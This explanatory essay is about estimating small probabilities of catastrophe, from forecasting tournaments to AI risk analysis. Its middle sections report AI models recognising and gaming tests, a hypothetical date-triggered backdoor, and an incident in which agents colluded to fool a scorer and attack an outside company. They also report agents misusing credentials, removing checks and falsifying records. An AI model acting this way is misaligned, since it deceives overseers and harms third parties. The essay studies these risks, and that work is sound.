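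A forecaster's average score over mixed questions is even less informative, because common events dominate it, as they did in the scoring of OpenAI's replay forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% worsens the expected score by 0.000081 per question, while forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens it by 0.01, more than 120 times as much.

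### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to elicit small probabilities of catastrophe ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the rest were experts on threats to humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally in mixed teams.

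The median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, an eightfold difference. For extinction from any cause, the medians were about 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit such questions badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Since nobody can be paid for a correct forecast of extinction, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. This is only a partial solution, because it encourages accuracy only if the others are well informed.

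The choice of participants also affects the result. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the findings, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord had put the total risk of extinction at 16%, and that its own author had put the risk from AI alone at 33%. Both estimates are far above either group's median, so a panel of people with similar views would have produced a much higher headline figure.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptical, including nine superforecasters, and eleven were concerned. After weeks of reading and argument, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical one. Part of the dispute was about timing. The median probability of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, including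 extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, was about 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group.

### What the short-term questions revealed

By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Outcome by 2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
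| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, neither group was clearly more accurate. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

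Forecasters who thought extinction was unlikely because powerful AI was far off now have a reason to raise their estimates. The results don't measure how probable a catastrophe is once such AI exists, which was the other half of the disagreement. Participants who forecast the short-term questions well also didn't lean noticeably towards high or low estimates of long-term risk. Forecasting a benchmark score is different from estimating a very small probability, so someone can misjudge how fast the score will rise and still be right about the probability of a one-in-1,000 event, or the reverse.

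### How the form of the question changes the answer

Some of the variation between people's estimates may come from converting beliefs into numbers. The institute tested this on members of the public. Respondents asked for a percentage gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others saw the odds of some familiar unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower.

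The second version asked people to write odds and also gave them examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Either could have affected the answers. A respondent who thinks in whole percentages has no answer between 0% and 1%, so someone who believes a risk is one in a million must either call it impossible or exaggerate it ten-thousandfold. The examples help people judge what a small number means, but they also act as anchors, which means that people start from them and adjust too little. If the examples had all been around one in 100, the answers might have been much higher.

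Anchors affect judgements even when they are irrelevant to the question. In a 1974 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a rigged wheel in front of people and asking them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found a similar effect in estimates of how many people die from various causes. They told one group that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor accidents and another that about 1,000 died from electrocution, then asked both groups to estimate the deaths from some 40 other causes. The second group generally gave lower figures. People in both groups overestimated rare causes such as botulism and underestimated common ones such as diabetes.

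The "1 in X" form is also hard to calculate with and distorts people's sense of how likely something is (Pighin, 2023). People tend to judge "1 in 13" as more likely than "10 in 130", although the two are equal. If "1 in 100" feels larger than "1%", a respondent who wants to convey a small risk may choose a larger X, which would lower the stated probability. But this effect is unlikely to explain more than a small part of a 750,000-fold difference.

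Mandel and Irwin (2023) gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both, and compared their interpretations with an official scale. Interpretations matched the scale better when readers saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Readers who saw numbers also distinguished low from high probabilities more clearly and less often answered 50%, which people tend to do when they mean that they have no idea. The experiment tested whether readers understood a stated probability, not whether the probability was right. Official scales are also coarse for low probabilities. The lowest band used by American intelligence agencies runs from 1% to 5%, so it cannot express most of the probabilities discussed here.

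Experts who have already worked out a view are probably less swayed by the form of the question than the public is, and superforecasters have more practice with small numbers, but the size of the difference is unknown. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, from the tournament's organisers, lists better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among five topics for further research. An analyst can meanwhile ask each expert for the probability both as a percentage and as "1 in X" odds. If the answers are 1% and 1 in 100,000, the expert has no stable estimate, and the analyst should report that instead of averaging the two.

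### One number from many

When experts disagree by orders of magnitude, the rule for combining their estimates can matter more than any discussion between them. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an accident at 0.01% and another at 10%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). The two odds are about 0.0001 and 0.111, and the square root of their product is about 0.0033. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.33%, so the arithmetic mean is about 15 times higher.

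The arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates is correct if one expert is right and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right. This is usually the case when experts hold rival theories, for instance about whether a certain kind of AI system would seek power at all. If one of two experts says 10%, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 10%, so the mean is at least 5% however low the other estimate is. The drawback is that the highest answers largely determine the mean. If 95 of 100 people say 0.01% and five say 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 2.5%.

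The geometric mean suits experts who share roughly the same evidence but differ because of errors of scale, some guessing ten times too high and others ten times too low. Averaging logarithms lets such errors cancel. The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the analyst updates each expert's estimate before combining them or combines them first. Suppose both experts learn something that multiplies the odds of the accident by ten. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 26% if the analyst updates first and 35% if the analyst combines first.

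The geometric mean of experts' estimates should be calculated from odds, because using probabilities gives inconsistent answers. If two experts put an event at 1% and 99%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is about 10% for the event happening and also about 10% for it not happening, when the two should add to 100%. With odds, both come to 50%.

An answer of zero causes a different problem, because a single zero makes any geometric mean zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which compares the median, the mean and both geometric means of the tournament's forecasts, leaves the zeros out. This avoids a result of zero but raises the estimate, because it removes the most sceptical participants. A median avoids both problems, but it ignores how far apart the answers are.

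Evidence on which rule is more accurate is mixed, and hardly any of it concerns rare events. Tests on questions about politics and current affairs have often favoured averaging log-odds, sometimes with the result then moved closer to 0 or 1. For uncertain quantities, Colson and Cooke defend arithmetic averaging of the experts' distributions. A common shortcut, averaging the experts' percentiles, concentrates the combined forecast too much where the experts agree. In 18 of the 33 studies, its forecasts were so overconfident that a standard test rejected them at the 5% level.

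For the two 2023 groups, whose medians were 20% and 0.12%, the arithmetic mean is 10% and the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.7%. The arithmetic mean is the better choice because the groups still disagreed about how the world works after weeks of argument, and errors of that kind don't cancel. But the 10% is about half of the concerned group's figure, so its accuracy depends on whether that group should get half the weight. An analyst who publishes both medians lets readers choose their own weights.

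## When the event cannot be sampled

Sampling works only if the event could occur during the test and somebody would be there to count it. It can fail because a model recognises the test and behaves differently, because the condition that triggers the behaviour does not exist yet, or because the behaviour appears only when many copies of a system interact. Some accidents would be so harmful that nobody can accept even one, and some would kill everyone who might have recorded them. Running more of the usual tests helps little in any of these cases. Analysts have to rely on near misses, deliberate searches and argument, and they must allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

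### Models that recognise a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought and counting how often it mentions being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, mentioned this unprompted in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, and that OpenAI's o3 later showed much stronger signs of awareness. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced the increase in o3 to one stage of its training, which was meant only to improve its abilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks.

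Not all later figures are higher. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but only 16% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

The number of remarks may also fall only because the model has stopped writing them down. One of OpenAI's tests pressures a model to falsify a log. In this test, between the end of the training stage above and o3's release, the share of runs in which the model reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or to leave this reasoning out.

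The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 not to lie, withhold information or secretly break rules. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, but the model also mentioned tests more openly. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from its reasoning and rarer when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

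A simple model shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. It recognises a share a of tests and mistakes a share b of real uses for tests. Testers then measure a rate of (1 − a)r, while the rate in use is (1 − b)r, so the real rate is higher by a factor of

(1 − b) / (1 − a).

If a is 80% and b is 10%, the real rate is 4.5 times the measured one. If a is 99.9%, the real rate is 900 times the measured one, and a million clean tests include only about 1,000 that the model took for real use. The upper bound on r is therefore about 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. A tester who knew a and b could correct for them, but if the model sometimes recognizes a test without saying so, remarks in its chain of thought give only a lower limit on a.

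After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that further training might only make models better at evading the monitoring system. METR considers this impossible to check in an ordinary evaluation before release, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

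### Tests that make a model look worse

A late-2026 OpenAI study found that models respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar real coding sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models, and the rate was lower in the test for all six, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. For this behaviour, raising the estimate on the assumption that models behave better in tests would have moved it in the wrong direction. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

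Models often misidentified the test's purpose, which probably explains only part of the gap. When a model correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When a model mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which would be a reason to ignore an unexpected warning, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. If every attempt had gone as well as those with the correct identification, the overall rate would have risen from 46.1% to 61.3%, an increase of less than half the largest gap. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

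*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests* reports that the reasoning model QwQ complied with 69.7% of harmful requests framed as hypothetical and 36.2% of those framed as real. A tester who used the hypothetical versions would have overestimated compliance with real requests almost twofold.

Both examples concern common behaviour, and a model might treat a rare chance to do serious harm quite differently. They show that no single safety factor can correct for evaluation awareness, because it can bias results in either direction depending on the test. A biased test can still help compare models. OpenAI notes that the models that scored higher for respecting warnings in the test also tended to do better in real use. Williams and colleagues found that replaying real conversations gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but that method also covers only situations that have already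 arisen.

### A trigger that does not exist yet

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that checks the year and behaves exactly as its developers want except in 2032, when it does something completely different. Under today's operational profile, the probability of the bad behaviour is essentially zero, but in 2032 it will be close to one.

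Many older programs store the time as a 32-bit count of seconds since 1970, which will overflow on 19 January 2038. Engineers can test for this fault now by setting a computer's clock forward, because the program reads the date from one place. But a language model can infer the date from anything in its input. Hilton points out that if testers change the dates on newspaper articles, a capable model will probably notice that the rest of the news doesn't fit the new dates.

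Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has such a trigger. A billion clean tests set in the present leave that figure at 1%, because the model would pass them whether or not it had the trigger. Tests that imitate 2032 are informative only if they would sometimes activate the trigger in a model that has it. If each test has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, then 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of revealing the trigger, and a clean result would lower the analyst's probability from 1% to about 0.05%. But she cannot measure that one in 1,000 chance on a model that may not have the trigger.

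Hilton proposes randomising the details that testers cannot get right, such as the president's name, so that at least a few of the resulting documents look authentic. An estimate based on the model's internals might then detect the danger even if no sampled document triggered it. Such methods do not yet work on models large enough to be useful.

The missing condition can also be an ability or a way of working that earlier systems lacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on one task for a long time. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures before restoring limited use.

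### Hundreds of agents acting together

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a hacking test to tens of thousands of agents that ran separately and were not supposed to communicate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is based on six days at OpenAI.

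Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They then worked together to fool the program that scored the test. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which helped it reach results no agent could have reached alone. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their tasks. The investigators think the main motive was to learn how the scoring worked.

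An estimate based on single agents would have missed this. Suppose each agent, tested alone, had a one in 1,000 chance of attacking an outside company. Among 1,200 independent agents, the expected number of attackers would be 1.2, and the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a million. Seven hundred agents could attack only because one agent's conduct changed what the others did.

Suppose each agent that joins a project recruits R others on average, much as each case in an epidemic infects others. One initial agent then leads to an average group of two if R is 0.5, and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the group may keep growing until there are no agents left to recruit. A small change in how easily agents find and persuade one another can therefore turn a minor fault into one that involves a great many agents, and a test with five agents is too small to show this.

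The independence assumption also affects estimates made after the event. Suppose 700 of, say, 20,000 agents were attackers. An analyst who treated each agent as a separate trial would report a rate of 3.5%, give or take less than a third of a percentage point. If she treated the whole batch as one trial, she would have one event in one trial, and the 95% range for the rate per batch would be 2.5% to 100%. That range is too wide to be useful, but the narrower one would be badly misleading as a forecast for the next batch.

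The investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, but those agents were often unreliable. Their data omitted a small fraction of the activity. The agents they studied included a highly persistent internal model, so a batch without it might behave differently.

Developers can run tests with many agents, and after July 2026 they have good reason to. But the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of agents, and a test as large as a real deployment can cause real damage, as this one did.

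### Accidents that nobody can afford to observe

The Alignment Research Center calls behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. A live trial might produce such behaviour quite easily, but producing it once would be the accident that the estimate was supposed to help prevent.

Testing a live system long enough to build a record without accidents risks causing one. If the true rate is at the upper bound given by the rule of three, the testing had a 95% chance of causing an accident before it finished. That risk is acceptable when the accident is a website showing the wrong page, but nobody would accept it for a system that could release a pathogen.

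Testers can replace the dangerous parts with imitations, such as a copy of a power grid's control system that is not connected to a grid. This makes the test less dangerous to run but easier for the system being tested to recognise. It also assumes that the imitation is cut off from the outside world. OpenAI ran its July test in an environment that was meant to be isolated, but Hugging Face was still attacked.

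### Disasters that leave no observers

Some possible disasters would leave no record at all, because everyone who could have kept one would be dead. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the past look safer than it was. Suppose a disaster strikes a planet with probability P in each era and, when it strikes, kills everyone with probability Q. Among the planets that still have inhabitants, the share whose history includes the disaster is

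P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

With P at 50% and Q at 90%, the share is about 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from the frequency in their own history would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches 100%, the share falls to zero whatever P is.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a safety argument that overlooked this point. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists argued that it was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and have not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noted that observers on any surviving planet could say the same. They repaired the argument using models of when planets formed, because if cosmic disasters were frequent, observers would be unlikely to find themselves on a planet that formed as late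 as the Earth. They put the risk from such experiments below one in a trillion per year.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the idea of a survivorship bias. People could not have observed their own extinction, but they might not have survived, and a high risk would have made that more likely. Their survival is therefore evidence that the risk is low. If the disaster always kills everyone, the chance of surviving ten eras is about 0.1% at a risk of 50% per era and 90% at a risk of 1%, so survival favours the lower risk by about 900 to 1. An analyst who takes survival for granted before looking at the record loses this evidence, because a clean history is then certain at either level of risk.

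The dispute is over whether survival counts as evidence about the risk. A person who pulls the trigger of an unfamiliar revolver ten times and hears only clicks has good reason to think it is empty, even though she would not have survived to observe a shot. Those who believe in the anthropic shadow can reply that in a large enough universe some planets always survive, and their inhabitants see a record without catastrophe whatever the risk. But the estimate is for the Earth, and the Earth's chance of surviving does depend on the risk. Thomas's reply therefore seems stronger, although it depends on contested views about what people may infer from their own existence.

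For new technology, it makes little difference whether we count our survival as evidence. Even if we count it in full, five years of capable AI agents without human extinction let us conclude with 95% confidence only that the annual risk is below 45%.

### Near misses as data

A precursor is an observed event that completes part of the path to a more serious event. Precursors are more common than the more serious event, and people usually survive to study them, so precursors can provide data when the more serious event cannot.

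The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed precursors systematically since 1979, after Lewis and colleagues recommended it in their review of the reactor study. To analyse an event at a plant, its analysts assign a failure probability of 1 to whatever failed and the usual failure probability to every other safeguard. They then use an event tree to calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged. An event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least one in 1,000.

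Near misses can show what the next accident will look like. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators misread the situation, but the reactor was at low power and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

If cᵢ is the chance that precursor i would have become an accident, and n is the exposure, the estimated accident rate is

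(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / n.

Suppose an operator finds five precursors in 10 million sessions with an AI agent, each with a 1% chance of having become a serious accident. That gives 0.05 expected accidents, or 5 per billion sessions. The rule of three, using only the absence of accidents, would give an upper bound of 300 per billion. The first figure is much lower because it assumes the remaining safeguards would have worked 99% of the time.

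Chance variation in a count of five near misses gives a 95% range of about 1.6 to 12 in a billion. Errors in the assumed 1% chance that a near miss becomes an accident can matter more. If one of the five had a 50% chance instead, the estimate would be 54 in a billion, and that event would account for more than nine-tenths of it. Analysts should therefore spend most of their effort on the few worst near misses.

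The sum can also count the same risk twice. In the earlier example with two independent safeguards, the agent's 1,000 destructive commands a month account for an expected 0.001 lost databases. The one command that gets past the filter accounts for the same 0.001, because the reviewer has a one in 1,000 chance of missing it. An analyst who scored both the blocked commands and the one that got through would report 0.002, twice the true rate. Scoring each path at only one stage avoids this error.

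Two other errors make the estimate too low. An accident that happens in a single step, with no recognisable near miss, contributes nothing to the sum. Operators also overlook precursors, and an AI system can make this worse by hiding them. Wijk and colleagues assessed transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though all the cases they saw were small.

The Hugging Face attack is a precursor. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. To estimate the rate of catastrophes from it, an analyst would need to know how likely such an attack was to become one. Nuclear analysts can base that probability on test data for valves and pumps. Nobody has comparable data on how a swarm of agents would get from one company's servers to a catastrophe, so the incident is better evidence about which safeguards need work than about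 the probability of disaster.

### Auditors that search for misbehaviour

Auditing agents are AI systems that search for ways to make another model misbehave. OpenAI gives them a lot of computing power and lets them change the tasks and environment and adapt each attempt to the model's last response. They have found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed checks that blocked progress, and fabricated records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

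When auditors keep changing the conditions until something goes wrong, their findings show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the results depend on the auditors' resources and methods of access. Doubling the computing power might double the number of failures found, even if the model stays the same.

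Once an auditor has found conditions in which a model misbehaves, an analyst can sometimes estimate how often this will happen in real use. She first writes new variations on those conditions and measures how often the model misbehaves in them. She needs new variations because the auditor's version is the one that happened to produce the misbehaviour. She then checks records of real use to see how often such conditions occur. If the model misbehaves in 30% of the variations, and the conditions occur in one of 2 million sessions, the rate is about 1.5 in 10 million. When the trigger does not exist yet, the second step is impossible, and the analyst can estimate only how often the model would misbehave if the conditions occurred, which is 30% in this example.

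That 30% is still useful because event trees and precursor analysis require conditional probabilities of this kind. OpenAI also uses the failures it elicits to check whether its safeguards would detect and contain them. If monitors catch 95 of 100 such failures, the analyst can use that measured rate for a branch of the event tree instead of guessing. However, failures that an auditor can elicit may be easier to catch than those it cannot.

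### The chance that the argument is wrong

When sampling is impossible, the estimate usually rests on a chain of reasoning. Ord and colleagues point out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that the probability of disaster is one in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster did happen, it would almost certainly be because the argument was wrong.

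Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction requires a serious and noticeable error, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. The safety argument for the Brookhaven collider took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

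Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model omitted a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. An error of calculation went unnoticed for nine years in a standard Java search routine, because the bug appeared only with very large lists.

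Extra uncertainty can lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but it is likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion because almost any other figure is higher. The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. If the argument gives 10%, the same second term raises the estimate only to about 10.0001%.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work can make a risk acceptable. Ord and colleagues reply that adding a second, independent argument reduces this problem. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using several arguments. It argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, black holes dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

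Independence is as hard to establish for arguments as for safeguards. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and they are independent, both are flawed one time in a million. If 10% of the flaws come from a shared assumption, both are flawed about one time in 10,000. With a one in 1,000 risk when both are flawed, the second term is one in a billion for the independent arguments and one in 10 million for those with the shared assumption.

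### How much of the correction is guesswork

The weak point of the correction is the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, and their one in 1,000 is an illustration. The result depends on it almost completely. The table keeps the reported figure at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Corrected estimate |
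|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

A critic can fairly say that the corrected "one in a million" is no better supported than the original "one in a billion". Both contain a number that nobody has measured, and the corrected figure is more likely to mislead because it looks more careful.

The objection rules out the corrected figure, but the criticism of the original figure still holds. Anyone who claims a risk of one in a billion implies that the second term is smaller than that. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, the risk given a flaw must be below one in a million, which needs a separate argument.

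Ord and colleagues use the formula to work back from an acceptable risk to what somebody would have to believe. For the Large Hadron Collider, they take the stakes as 6.5 billion lives and suppose for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, which they consider generous, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think claiming this without a substantive argument would be overly bold. Physicists who regard the disaster as absurd even without the safety report would disagree, but they would still have to defend a particular number.

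If an argument fails, the analyst falls back on what she would have believed without it. When testers can sample the behaviour, this fallback estimate is less arbitrary because it includes the test record. After a million clean and representative sessions, the fallback risk per session is at most about 3 in a million, so a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed adds at most about 3 in a billion to the estimated risk. When the event cannot be sampled, there is no such limit. The fallback is then a loose base rate or a judgement, and the corrected estimate is only as reliable as that fallback.

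Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate becomes an average of one in a billion, weighted at 90%, and one in a million, weighted at 10%. That gives about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the reported figure. This addresses doubts about their method but not the objection above, because the one-in-a-million figure depends on the same illustrative guess.

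### Ranges, or no number at all

An analyst who cannot defend a single figure can report a range. In the table, a reader who accepts the chance of a flaw but has no view of the risk that follows from it should report a probability between one in a billion and one in 10,000. If the acceptable limit is one in 1,000, the whole range is below it and the decision is clear. If the limit is one in 10 million, the evidence has not shown that the system is acceptable, and the range shows which number needs more work. Taking the middle of the range would hide this, as it did when the reactor study used a geometric mean for the three control rods.

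A range can be misleading too. Its ends may be as invented as any point inside it, and readers tend to assume the true value is very unlikely to lie outside it. The analyst should state which inputs were measured and which were chosen, and what would have to be true for the value to fall beyond each end.

The case for giving no number is strongest when the invented part of an estimate determines the result. People tend to repeat a figure such as "one in a million" without its caveats, anchor on it, and compare it with measured risks such as flying. Arguing about the figure can also take effort away from safeguards. Aviation regulators already avoid assigning failure probabilities to software. The main standard, DO-178, instead requires more thorough development and checking when a failure would have worse consequences. The same approach could work for AI agents, for example by requiring two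 separate approvals before any agent can reach a dangerous system, however unlikely misuse seems.

The case against omitting a probability is that releasing a system implies one, whether or not anyone writes it down. If a release is worth $1 billion and the accident would cost $10 trillion, a company that goes ahead based on expected value is acting as if the accident's probability were below one in 10,000. Leaving out the number makes that assumption harder to challenge, and people may treat a risk without a number as zero. Even a rule based on severity must allow some systems and forbid others, so somebody still has to judge how much protection is enough.

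A company can state the implied limit without claiming to know the probability. In this example, it would write in its safety report that release is justified only if the risk is below one in 10,000, and list the evidence that the risk is that low and the assumptions that remain untested. Critics could then challenge a specific claim. If the company cannot give reasons to believe the risk is below the limit, it has no basis for the release, even if it makes its estimate more precise.
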